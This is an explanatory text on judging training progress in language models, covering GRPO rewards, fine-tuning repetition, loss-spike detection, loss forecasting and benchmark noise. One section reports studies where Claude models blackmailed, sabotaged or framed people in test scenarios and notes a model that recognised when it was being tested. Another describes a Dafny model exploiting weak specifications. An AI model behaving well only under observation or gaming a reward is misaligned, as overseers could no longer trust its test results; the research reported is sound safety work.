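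If two of the eight answers to a prompt are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward gives no training signal on that prompt.

In GRPO, the advantages for each prompt add up to zero, so the main term of the loss starts each update at about zero whether the model is good or bad, and its curve does not show progress. People instead watch the training reward, which is the average reward on the answers the model has just written. The training data change with the model because its current weights generate the answers.

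The average reward on prompts the model has not trained on is an unbiased estimate of the expected reward on a new prompt, for the same reason that the batch loss is unbiased in single-pass training. Once the prompts repeat, the average is usually too high. Some variants of GRPO also drop prompts on which all the answers earned the same reward, which can change the average. If a model always solves six prompts out of ten, never solves two, and solves the other two half the time, its average reward is 0.7 over all ten prompts but 0.5 over those that remain.

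### Repeating a small fine-tuning set

Validation loss can start rising very early in fine-tuning. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained Qwen3 and Llama models on data from four commercial tasks, and validation loss began to rise after about two epochs. With further epochs, answer quality, as scored by an evaluation built for each task, did not improve, and the models got worse at following general instructions, so stopping at the lowest validation loss would have worked well. With the model family, dataset and recipe held fixed, lower loss was associated with better answers, although the rank correlation varied from −0.38 to −0.88. The relationship did not carry over from one model family to another.

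The opposite happened in Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned base models on long worked solutions and kept the number of updates at 51,200, so that more epochs meant fewer distinct examples. Repetition helped greatly, even while validation loss rose. As a possible stopping signal, they tracked training token accuracy, the share of tokens in the training answers for which the model's top choice is the right one. The table gives average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks, with training token accuracy in brackets:

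| Epochs | Distinct examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% (75.7%) | 15.0% (76.6%) | 8.4% (76.6%) |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% (92.2%) | 33.4% (91.6%) | 29.1% (96.1%) |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% (98.0%) | 37.6% (97.7%) | 25.7% (99.9%) |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% (100%) | 36.2% (100%) | 22.9% (100%) |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% (100%) | 30.4% (100%) | 12.4% (100%) |

Kopiczko and colleagues suggest stopping training once a model has memorised its training answers, because benchmark accuracy stopped improving at about that point. This would have been too late for Qwen3-4B, whose benchmark accuracy peaked at eight epochs and had dropped 3.4 points by the time its training token accuracy reached 99.9%. After that, token accuracy could hardly change, while benchmark accuracy fell by more than half. The longest runs also used the fewest distinct examples, so the table cannot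 separate the harm of repetition from the harm of having less data.

Much of the gain came from completing more answers within the length limit, since an unfinished answer counts as wrong. Olmo3-7B completed only 24% of its answers after one epoch and about 89% after 32. This may also explain the conflict with the commercial tasks, if the models there could already produce complete answers. Too much repetition can still reduce accuracy. In an experiment in *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025), accuracy on mathematics peaked at around 50 epochs and then fell sharply.

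### Accuracy before memorisation

Training accuracy can help forecast test performance if it is recorded early enough. In *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?* (2024), Kang, Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the same model with different learning rates. Several reached nearly perfect training accuracy, but their test accuracies were far apart. Some copies had learned to solve many of the training problems in their own words before they could reproduce the solutions in the training data, while others went straight from giving wrong answers to reproducing those solutions.

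Pre-memorisation training accuracy measures this difference:

1. After each epoch, draw several answers from the model for every training problem and record the share with the right final answer.
2. Compute the model's perplexity on the printed solution. If it is at or below a threshold p, count the problem as memorised and replace its accuracy for that epoch with zero.
3. For each problem, take the highest of these values so far.
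4. If the model's present accuracy on the problem is lower than that, use the present accuracy instead.
5. Average over all the training problems.

Here is an invented example with p = 1.2. Each cell gives accuracy, then perplexity:

| Problem | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Pre-memorisation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40%, 2.0 | 80%, 1.5 | 100%, 1.05 | 80% |
| B | 0%, 2.4 | 10%, 1.6 | 100%, 1.04 | 10% |
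| C | 60%, 1.8 | 70%, 1.4 | 60%, 1.3 | 60% |

By epoch 3 the model has memorised A and B, so their scores of 100% do not count towards pre-memorisation accuracy. It never memorised C, but its accuracy there has fallen from 70% to 60%. Ordinary training accuracy is 87%, and pre-memorisation accuracy is 50%.

The researchers tested the measure on Llama3 8B and Gemma2 9B, with training runs that differed in learning rate, number of epochs and amount of data. These are the shares of the variation in test accuracy that it accounted for (R²):

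| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3 8B | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Gemma2 9B | 0.97 | 0.88 |

The two accuracies were also roughly equal, so a pre-memorisation accuracy of 50% meant a test accuracy of about 50%. For Llama3 8B on GSM8K, three older measures, including gradient variance, were much worse at predicting the gap between training and test accuracy.

This measure predicted test performance far better than the training-side measures for image networks did, but Kang, Setlur and colleagues chose its threshold, p, by trying a range of values for each model and task. Someone with a new model would probably need test results from a few runs to find a value that works, and could then use it for other learning rates and dataset sizes. Many points on their plots are checkpoints from the same runs, so the points are not independent. The method also requires problems that have a checkable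 answer and more than one way to reach it. The test problems came from the same source as the training problems.

Pre-memorisation accuracy is also informative about individual problems. When the researchers started the model's answer with a neutral phrase such as "We know that", accuracy dropped most on training problems with low pre-memorisation accuracy. Collecting more problems of that kind took half to two-thirds as much data as random collection to achieve the same improvement.

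### Choosing a model for reinforcement learning

Many developers fine-tune a model and then apply reinforcement learning, often with a different team in charge of each stage. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) found that the fine-tuned model with the highest score can be the wrong one to pass on to reinforcement learning. Mistral-NeMo-12B kept improving for up to four epochs of fine-tuning, but fine-tuning beyond two epochs did not improve its result after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-4B's score well above the base model's but lowered its score after reinforcement learning. Training on the shortest worked solutions gave quick gains at first but a worse model in the end.

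They compared two other predictors with the fine-tuned model's score. One was its loss on held-out worked solutions. The other was Pass@64, the share of problems that it solves at least once in 64 attempts. This table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and the actual results after reinforcement learning, on seven mathematics benchmarks:

| What differed between the fine-tuned models | Model | Score in one attempt | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
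|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs and number of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Epochs and number of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Which examples they trained on | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Which examples they trained on | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Pass@64 may do well because GRPO can only reinforce correct answers that the model sometimes produces. Suppose model A always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while model B solves every problem 40% of the time. Model A scores higher on a single attempt, 50% against 40%, but GRPO has nothing to reinforce on the problems it fails. Model B's Pass@64 is practically 100%, and it has much more room to improve. Fine-tuning for many epochs tends to make a model more like A by making its answers less varied, as in the over-memorisation described earlier.

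The last two rows have no entries for held-out loss because each set of training examples had its own validation set, and losses on different texts are not comparable. In the first two rows, held-out loss predicted about as well as Pass@64 and took much less compute. A rise in validation loss seemed harmless to Kopiczko and colleagues, who tested their models straight after fine-tuning, but here it predicted worse performance after reinforcement learning.

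The study used more than a million GPU hours, but its correlations cover only two models and one subject. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues excluded the Qwen3 models from the correlations because those models' final results were nearly the same regardless of fine-tuning. They also report the best performance among several checkpoints of each reinforcement-learning run, which somewhat inflates the final scores.

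### Reinforcement learning on one example

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single question about the pressure of wind on a sail. They copied the question 128 times to fill each batch and drew eight answers per copy, for 1,024 attempts per step.

Training accuracy levelled off near 100% before step 100. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks then rose 3.4 points by step 1,540. With a different training problem, the average rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Late in training, the model's answers to the sail question mixed correct working with unreadable text in several languages, but its answers to test problems stayed readable and accurate.

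The reward can continue to update the model after the training curve flattens. At 99% training accuracy, a group of eight answers contains at least one mistake 7.7% of the time, so about ten of the 128 groups in each step still produce an update. The training loss also included an entropy term, which favours more varied answers. Without this term, test accuracy improved little after step 150.

Wang and colleagues distinguish this late improvement from grokking because weight decay made almost no difference. Accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark was 71.8% with the reward term alone and 71.4% with weight decay added.

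The late gain of 3.4 points is modest evidence, because three of the six benchmarks have only 30 or 40 questions and step 1,540 was probably picked afterwards for its high score. The total improvement is also less remarkable than it looks. Much of it came from correcting the format of the model's answers. Training with only the entropy term, and no reward, raised MATH500 accuracy from 36.0% to 63.4%, while training on the sail question raised it to about 74%. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, training on the same question raised the six-benchmark average only from 17.5% to 19.0%.

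The experiment shows that test accuracy can keep rising after training accuracy has saturated, but it gives no general reason to train for longer. When the researchers used 1,209 problems, test accuracy did not improve noticeably after about step 1,000, even though training accuracy had not saturated after 2,000 steps.

### Training reward and test accuracy

If training reward forecast test accuracy, runs with a higher reward should produce better models. Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitLens*, found no such relationship when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on seven different selections of mathematics problems. The correlation between training reward and benchmark accuracy was −0.18 across runs and +0.03 across the averages for the seven selections. Four of them show the pattern:

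| Training problems | Training reward | GSM8K | Minerva Math | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMR, a set picked by an earlier method | 0.775 | 85.4% | 21.2% | 70.9% |
| Random tenth of the main pool | 0.470 | 83.8% | 19.6% | 69.1% |
| Tenth that least activated certain parts of the model | 0.265 | 85.8% | 22.5% | 68.6% |
| Whole pool of about 17,000 | 0.200 | 83.7% | 17.5% | 67.9% |

Each selection contained different problems, so its training reward depends on how hard those problems were as well as how much the model had learned. A model that earns 0.775 on easy problems is not necessarily better than one that earns 0.265 on hard ones. The samples are also small. With only 29 runs across the seven selections, a correlation of −0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.2. For the correlation across the seven selections' averages, the range is about −0.7 to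 +0.8.

Chen, Jiao and colleagues write that the selection of training problems with the lowest reward generalised best. But in their table, the whole pool had an even lower reward, and the selection they single out scored worst of the seven on three of the five main benchmarks. Their results are a good reason not to choose training problems by the reward they produce, but provide little evidence about whether a rising reward within one run is a good sign.

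Comparing training methods on the same problems avoids having to compare scores across unequal problem sets. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), standard GRPO reached a much higher training reward than a variant that periodically simplified the weight updates, but it had no matching advantage on the test set.

For a single run, there is an example in a thesis by Tan (2026), *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*. The model had to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier can prove that a program meets a formal specification. A program earned 1 if it passed the verifier and 0.1 if it merely compiled. There were 618 training prompts and 265 validation prompts:

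| Step | Training reward | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.022 |
| 430 | 0.595 | 0.581 |
| 500 | 0.752 | 0.539 |

This may be ordinary overfitting, but the fall of 0.042 in validation reward is weak evidence by itself. Each validation figure is based on one answer to each of 265 prompts and has a standard error of about 0.03, and 0.581 was the highest of about a hundred evaluations. The training figures are noisier still because each training batch held only 16 prompts. Tan's observation that validation reward was lower than training reward on average is more convincing.

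The larger problem was the reward, because some specifications were so weak that a trivial program satisfied them. One task required only that the result be at least zero, so a program that always returned zero passed. Other specifications contained a function that already computed the answer. The validation tasks came from the same source and had the same flaws, so the validation curve rose along with the training curve while the model learned shortcuts, and could not show that anything was wrong. This is a failure of the third premise, that the measured quantity tracks what people care about.

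Tan then removed the poorly specified tasks, drew others from a wider collection and trained again. Validation reward peaked at 0.247 and fell to 0.097, and this time training reward fell too, from 0.197 to 0.090. Training reward alone would therefore have shown the decline only in the second run.

A guarantee based on training reward is possible if the update to the model is small enough. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected reward on new prompts falls short of the training reward by no more than about

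√( (C × ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m )

Here m is the number of training prompts, C is the number of bits needed to store the change in the weights, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The formula assumes many sampled answers per prompt. With 10,000 prompts, δ at 5% and an update of 100 bits, the margin is 6.4 percentage points. With an update of a million bits, it is nearly 600 points, too large to guarantee anything. Zhu and colleagues therefore compressed their updates heavily. The compressed updates kept 84% to 97% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning and gave guarantees within 6% to 11% of the measured accuracy. The guarantee covers only new prompts from the same source as the training prompts.

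### Which rule the model learned

Two models can do equally well on tests that resemble their training data and differ on other tests. Wang and colleagues trained one copy of a model on a single geometry problem and another on 1,209 problems. The two had almost the same average on the mathematics benchmarks, 35.7% and 35.9%. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the first scored 55.8% and the second 42.2%, below the 48.0% the model scored before this training.

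The fourth premise, that the evaluation data resemble the training data, matters even more when developers train a model to behave well, because they cannot test every situation it will meet. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this in Anthropic's Claude models. Their tests were fictional scenarios in which the model works towards a goal and could advance it by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them. The researchers fine-tuned it on several kinds of data:

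| Fine-tuning data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of these | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About the same as the larger set |

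Training on scenarios like the tests nearly eliminated the misbehaviour the tests measure but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Models trained on the advice data did better on an audit of this kind, although in that data the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice.

A model can score well on cases like its training data by following more than one rule. It might have learned not to harm people to reach a goal, or it might have learned to decline when a scenario contains a strong goal, a convenient secret and a threat of shutdown. Both rules give perfect results on the tests. If a model passes 1,000 of them without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3%, but only on scenarios from the same source. More tests of the same kind would make that estimate more precise, but they could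 not determine which rule the model follows. Similarly, in Amir's theorem, one training run is right under one evaluation distribution and wrong under another.

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those used to test for blackmail, and the model's blackmail rate was close to zero. Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models. Those models differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data. The low rate is also suspect because, according to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested, and a model that behaved well only during tests could also get a perfect score.

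Some training that looked nothing like the tests still improved test results. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on stories about AI systems that act well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. This lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Because the documents did not describe the test scenarios, the improvement is better evidence that the models learned a general rule than a similar score would be after training on near copies of the tests.

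Even so, such transfer is not reliable. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early negative results from training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems. Documents about bad behaviour made the model behave worse in settings close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after later reasoning training. On more realistic chat and agent tests, models trained on either kind of document scored similarly. OpenAI and Anthropic used different models, documents and later training, and neither study shows which of these differences determines whether the effect transfers. Anthropic's experiments also used mainly its small and mid-sized models, and its audits cover a finite list of failures.

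## Monitoring a training run

Engineers have to decide whether to intervene in a training run before they can test the finished model. Teams that trained open language models in 2025 and 2026 have published what they recorded, how often they tested their models and what made them intervene.

### What teams record

*K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's report on six open models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, gives one of the fullest accounts. The team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps so that it could rewind a run after a fault. It later deleted most of them, usually keeping one every 5,000 steps for evaluation. For the largest model, 5,000 steps cover about 168 billion tokens. That model's weights take up 758 gigabytes, so keeping a copy from every 250 steps of pretraining would have required nearly 1,400 terabytes, compared with 68 terabytes for a copy from every 5,000.

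*K2-V2* (2025), the team's report on an earlier model, lists three signals of instability: spikes in the loss, the length of the gradient and the length of the weight vector. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) adds hardware measurements. While training SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the company tracked GPU temperatures, memory use and throughput, which it expected to stay between 13,500 and 14,000 tokens per second. When throughput dropped sharply within hours of the launch, engineers found an overfull storage system and then a fault in the software that feeds data to the model.

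Teams also test checkpoints on benchmarks during the run, which turns those benchmarks into validation sets. The developers of Olmo 3, another open model, therefore set some benchmarks aside and did not run them before release, according to *Olmo 3* (2025).

### Faults that show in the training loss

Training already computes the loss at every step, so monitoring it takes no extra computation. Even where the loss is a poor predictor of test performance, it can reveal bad data, software bugs and divergence, in which the loss climbs and does not come back down.

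To find spikes, the K2 Team compares each loss with the median over a recent window, about 1% of the run:

z = (loss − recent median) / (1.4826 × recent median absolute deviation)

The denominator is about one standard deviation when the noise is normally distributed, and a few extreme values hardly affect it. The team counts a z above 5 as a spike. In one case from *K2-Horizon*, the loss jumped from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, a z of about 15, and training continued unaffected.

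Every half hour, a separate program checked the largest model's latest losses and restarted training from an earlier checkpoint if ten consecutive losses all exceeded 0.97 and at least one exceeded 1.2. Fixed limits like these suit only one data mixture. When the team changed the mixture partway through, the average loss rose from 0.88 to 1.10 and ended at 0.98, so an ordinary loss on the new data could exceed the 0.97 limit.

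Restarting from the latest checkpoint did not always help. Near step 199,540, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to as high as 18. The team restarted repeatedly from step 199,500, but five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 failed there again. Only rewinding to step 196,000 got the run past that point. During pretraining, the team rewound this model beyond the latest checkpoint 40 times, 35 of them after a spike. The length of the gradient was useful as a warning only in the last ten steps before a spike, when the spike may already have begun.

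Most spikes are harmless, which is easy to check with a held-out set. *BioMatrix* (2026) compared checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike in the training of two biological language models and found practically the same validation loss.

Bad data can push the loss up or down. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a language model for programming, describes two early spikes caused by sequences with hardly any variety, such as one token repeated 8,192 times. The developers removed every sequence with fewer than 82 distinct tokens. They also saw 16 regular dips in each phase of training. These came from exact duplicates, which are easy to predict and which their software had sorted into the same place in each of 16 files. The dips had no measurable effect on training, so the developers left the duplicates in.

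A logged quantity can change even when the model does not. Halfway through the same run, the developers moved from 32 machines to 16, and a loss that measures how evenly the model uses its specialised sub-networks dropped noticeably. It dropped because the software averaged this loss over a different number of small batches after the move.

### A fault that the loss curve missed

SmolLM3's training loss looked normal for the first trillion of a planned 11 trillion tokens, and its benchmark scores were rising. But Hugging Face had saved checkpoints of its previous model, SmolLM2, and that smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, had scored higher at the same stage of training. The two models used different tokenisers and data, so their loss curves would have been a poor comparison.

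The engineers had tested nearly every other change separately, so they suspected tensor parallelism, which splits each weight matrix across several GPUs. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without it, and the version with it had a higher loss and lower benchmark scores. The two GPUs in that run had used the same random seed, so the two parts of each matrix started with correlated weights and the model learned less efficiently.

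Hugging Face corrected the random seeds and restarted training, discarding about 9% of the planned run. It expected the faulty run to produce a model no better than SmolLM2 at almost twice the cost. The falling loss showed that the model was learning, but without a comparable healthy run, nobody could tell from the loss that it was learning too slowly.

Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, built such a reference from smaller models. They divided each training loss by its final value and plotted it against the fraction of training completed. Curves for models of different sizes then nearly coincided, provided that three things matched:

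- the number of training tokens per parameter;
- the learning-rate schedule;
- the share of the run over which the optimiser in effect averages its updates, which depends on the learning rate and weight decay.

The final loss is unknown during a run, so the researchers divided the loss by the number that best aligned its curve with the small model's between 25% and 50% of training. When they trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model, the raw loss visibly rose only after 90% of training, but the rescaled loss had begun to drift from the curve of a 500-million-parameter model at about 60%. The job had restarted on different machines at that point, and they found a numerical error that occurred only at certain batch sizes.

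A bug is not the only possible cause of a mismatch between the curves. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) reports that they also stop coinciding when the learning rate is not adjusted to the model's width.

A training loss that is lower than forecast can also be misleading. Bergsma and colleagues found that late in the longest runs of their larger models, the training loss improved disproportionately while the held-out loss stayed as projected. In small trials for *K2-Horizon*, halving the batch size lowered the training loss by 2.7% to 5.1%, but the change in validation loss ranged from −1.1% to +0.1%. Measuring held-out loss is therefore worth the small extra effort even in pretraining, where it usually agrees with the training loss.

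### Forecasting the end of a run

The usual way to forecast loss is to fit a power law to the loss so far and extend it. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) tests this on a 2-billion-parameter model by fitting the curve to the first 120 billion tokens and forecasting the loss at 200 billion. The forecasts were close for three of four learning rates. At the lowest rate, the model was still improving so steadily that the fitted curve fell too steeply.

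Most runs lower the learning rate towards the end, and the loss then drops in a way that a plain power law does not anticipate. A model with one weight w shows why. Let its loss be hw²/2, and let each gradient contain random noise with variance s², because each batch is only a sample. At a constant learning rate ε, the weight never settles at zero. It keeps bouncing around with a variance of about εs²/(2h), which leaves

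excess loss ≈ ε × s² / 4

Cutting the learning rate to a tenth eventually removes nine tenths of this excess loss. A curve fitted while the rate was constant includes the excess in its permanent floor, so its forecast is too high. Using a lower rate from the start doesn't solve the problem, because smaller steps also slow learning.

Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, include the schedule in the formula:

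loss = L₀ + A × S^(−α) − (sum of the gains from all cuts in the learning rate so far)

gain from one cut = B × (size of the cut) × [1 − (1 + C × η^(−γ) × R)^(−β)]

Here S is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far, so it measures progress better than the number of steps. R is the same sum since the learning rate was cut, and η is the learning rate just after the cut. The reduction in loss from a cut starts at zero and grows towards a limit. In one experiment, the researchers cut the rate from 0.0003 to 0.00009 after 8,000 steps, and the loss gradually fell to about 0.09 below that of a constant-rate run with the same S.

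They fitted the seven constants to three runs with different schedules, the longest of 24,000 steps, and used them to predict runs with other schedules and up to 72,000 steps. The mean absolute error was 0.0039 for a model with 25 million parameters, 0.0038 for 100 million and 0.0053 for 400 million, compared with 0.0047, 0.0068 and 0.0071 for an earlier formula.

An error of 0.005 is small compared with a drop of 0.09, but too large to distinguish two runs whose final losses differ by 0.003. The formula also needs two or three complete runs of the same model, which few teams could afford at full scale. It is simpler to use the formula to explain a loss curve after the run. *Puro-2B* (2026) does this for a 2-billion-parameter model and concludes that an ordinary run's effective learning rate had fallen too early, leaving less to gain from lowering it at the end.

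Bergsma and colleagues extend a partial training curve along the matching curve of a small model, which avoids full-size trial runs. They used this method to choose the weight decay for larger models. The choice was nearly as good as the best one when made after 30% of training for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and after 10% for one with 3.3 billion. Picking the run that was ahead at the time failed for the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

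Another option is to remove the late drop. The optimiser in *ScheduleFree+* (2026) averages the weights throughout training instead of following a schedule that lowers the learning rate. The loss after t steps then closely follows

loss = c + a / √(t + b)

For a 500-million-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, a curve fitted to the run between 5% and 15% of the way through predicted the rest almost exactly. Reinforcement learning on mathematics can be similarly regular. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) fitted curves to the first 30% of steps, and they closely matched the remainder. All these forecasts assume that the data, software and hardware keep working as before.

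### Noise in benchmark scores

Benchmark scores can catch what the loss misses, but they fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) reported in *Signal and Noise* that the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model differed by up to 1.7 percentage points on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. If the noise is normally distributed, that range implies a standard deviation of about 0.4 points for a single checkpoint and 0.6 points for the difference between two. If the fluctuations were independent, averaging five checkpoints on each side would reduce the latter to 0.26. Averaging cannot remove the error from using a limited number of questions, because every checkpoint answers the same ones.

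Heineman and colleagues compare this noise with the differences that a benchmark is meant to detect:

signal = (highest score − lowest score among comparable models) / average score

noise = standard deviation of one model's last checkpoints / its average score

If models score between 40% and 50%, and a typical model's score fluctuates by 0.5 points, the signal-to-noise ratio is 10 / 0.5 = 20.

Using models trained on 25 text collections, they tested whether this ratio predicts how often small models rank a pair of collections in the same order as models with 1 billion parameters do. Benchmarks with a higher ratio showed more agreement, and the ratio accounted for 63% of the variation in agreement between benchmarks.

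Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints raised agreement from 68.9% to 71.3% for a combined score on 30 benchmarks. On single benchmarks, the change was mostly a point or less, and sometimes negative. Using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios made rankings 2.6 points more consistent than using the full exam. The researchers tried subsets of every size, so part of that gain may be luck.

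The largest improvements came from replacing accuracy with the loss on the correct answer, in bits per byte. These results are for models with 150 million parameters predicting the ranking at 1 billion:

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Pairs in the same order, usual score | Pairs in the same order, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
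| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| HellaSwag (likeliest continuation) | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |

Heineman and colleagues define agreement by comparing small and large models on the same measure, so a consistent ranking in bits per byte does not guarantee the same ranking in accuracy. Inferring the accuracy ranking from bits per byte still depends on the third premise, that the loss tracks the metric of interest.

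Some swings in benchmark scores are far larger than ordinary noise. At one checkpoint of the 3.7-billion-parameter model in *K2-Horizon*, scores fell by about 28 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and by about 15 on GSM8K, although the loss did not spike. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint evaluated. Testing a neighbouring checkpoint before rewinding a run takes little effort and would have prevented a false alarm here.

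### Common patterns and how to check them

Each of these patterns has several possible causes, and most of them can be separated without another training run:

| Pattern | Possible causes | Cheapest check |
|---|---|---|
| Training and held-out loss both fall | Healthy learning; a fault that slows learning; copies of held-out examples in the training data | Compare benchmark scores with an earlier model's at the same stage, and search the training data for held-out examples |
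| Training loss falls, held-out loss rises | Overfitting; growing overconfidence; the rise in epoch-wise double descent | Plot the held-out error, and the held-out loss after temperature scaling |
| Held-out loss rises, accuracy stays level | Overconfidence; over-memorisation in a language model | Apply temperature scaling; for a language model, also count the problems it solves at least once in several attempts |
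| Training accuracy is perfect, test accuracy is poor | A fault in the test code; different test data; memorisation; grokking that has yet to happen | Run the test code on training examples, then on a random held-out part of the training collection |
| Training reward rises, test accuracy stays flat | Memorised prompts; easier prompts; a flawed reward; a noisy test | Score new prompts from the same source, and read some of the answers that earned a high reward |

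When a classifier has perfect training accuracy but poor test accuracy, the first check is to run the test code on the training examples. If accuracy is low there too, the code is at fault, perhaps because it prepares the inputs differently. If accuracy is high, the model can then be tested on the random held-out part of the data. If it does well on that part, the test data probably come from a different distribution. If it does badly, it has memorised its training set, and no quick check or warning signal can reliably predict whether it would grok, or start to generalise, with further training.

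In reinforcement learning, if the reward rises on training prompts but stays flat on new ones, this suggests that the model has memorised the old prompts or that the training prompts have become easier. If the reward also rises on new prompts but the answers are bad, the reward is flawed. If the answers are good but the test score has not improved, the test may be too noisy to detect the improvement, or may measure a different skill.

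### Training past a plateau

While the learning rate is still high, a flat loss is weak evidence that a model has stopped improving, because noise from large steps can hide progress that appears only once the rate comes down. Under a warmup-stable-decay schedule, the rate stays constant after warmup until the trainer decides to finish, then falls to zero, typically over the last 10% of the run. To test a plateau, the trainer can copy two checkpoints from different points on it, train both copies with the same learning-rate decay and compare their held-out losses.

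Averaging the weights of several recent checkpoints takes even less compute and has a similar effect. The K2 Team averaged four checkpoints of its largest model, taken 1,500 steps apart, instead of running a final decay before the next stage of training. If such averages are still improving along the plateau, the model is still improving too.

Loss becomes harder to reduce as training continues. Under the formula in *ScheduleFree+*, halving the remaining distance to the lowest reachable loss takes about four times as many steps. Whether the extra training is worthwhile depends on how large it is relative to the whole project. After 30 billion tokens of training to handle long texts, Mellum 2's scores on a test of that skill were within about a point of their final values. Its developers continued to 117 billion tokens because the model was still changing how it distributed work among its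 sub-networks. The gain was small, but the additional tokens came to less than 1% of those used in pretraining.

Waiting for a late jump in test accuracy is a much worse use of compute than changing the training setup and trying again. Suppose a stuck run has a 5% chance of recovering if it continues to ten times its present length. Each attempt uses as much compute as nine more runs of the original length, so one success takes the equivalent of 180 such runs on average. The same compute would be enough for many trials with more data, different weight decay or corrected labels.

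Stopping is also easier to undo than continuing if the trainer keeps a checkpoint that was saved before the learning rate came down and includes the optimiser's running averages as well as the weights. In *K2-Horizon*, the second phase of the largest model's pretraining started from the weights alone, and the team had to gradually raise the learning rate again over 1,000 steps. With a complete checkpoint, a trainer can stop at the plateau, test the model on its intended task and resume later if the results justify the expense.
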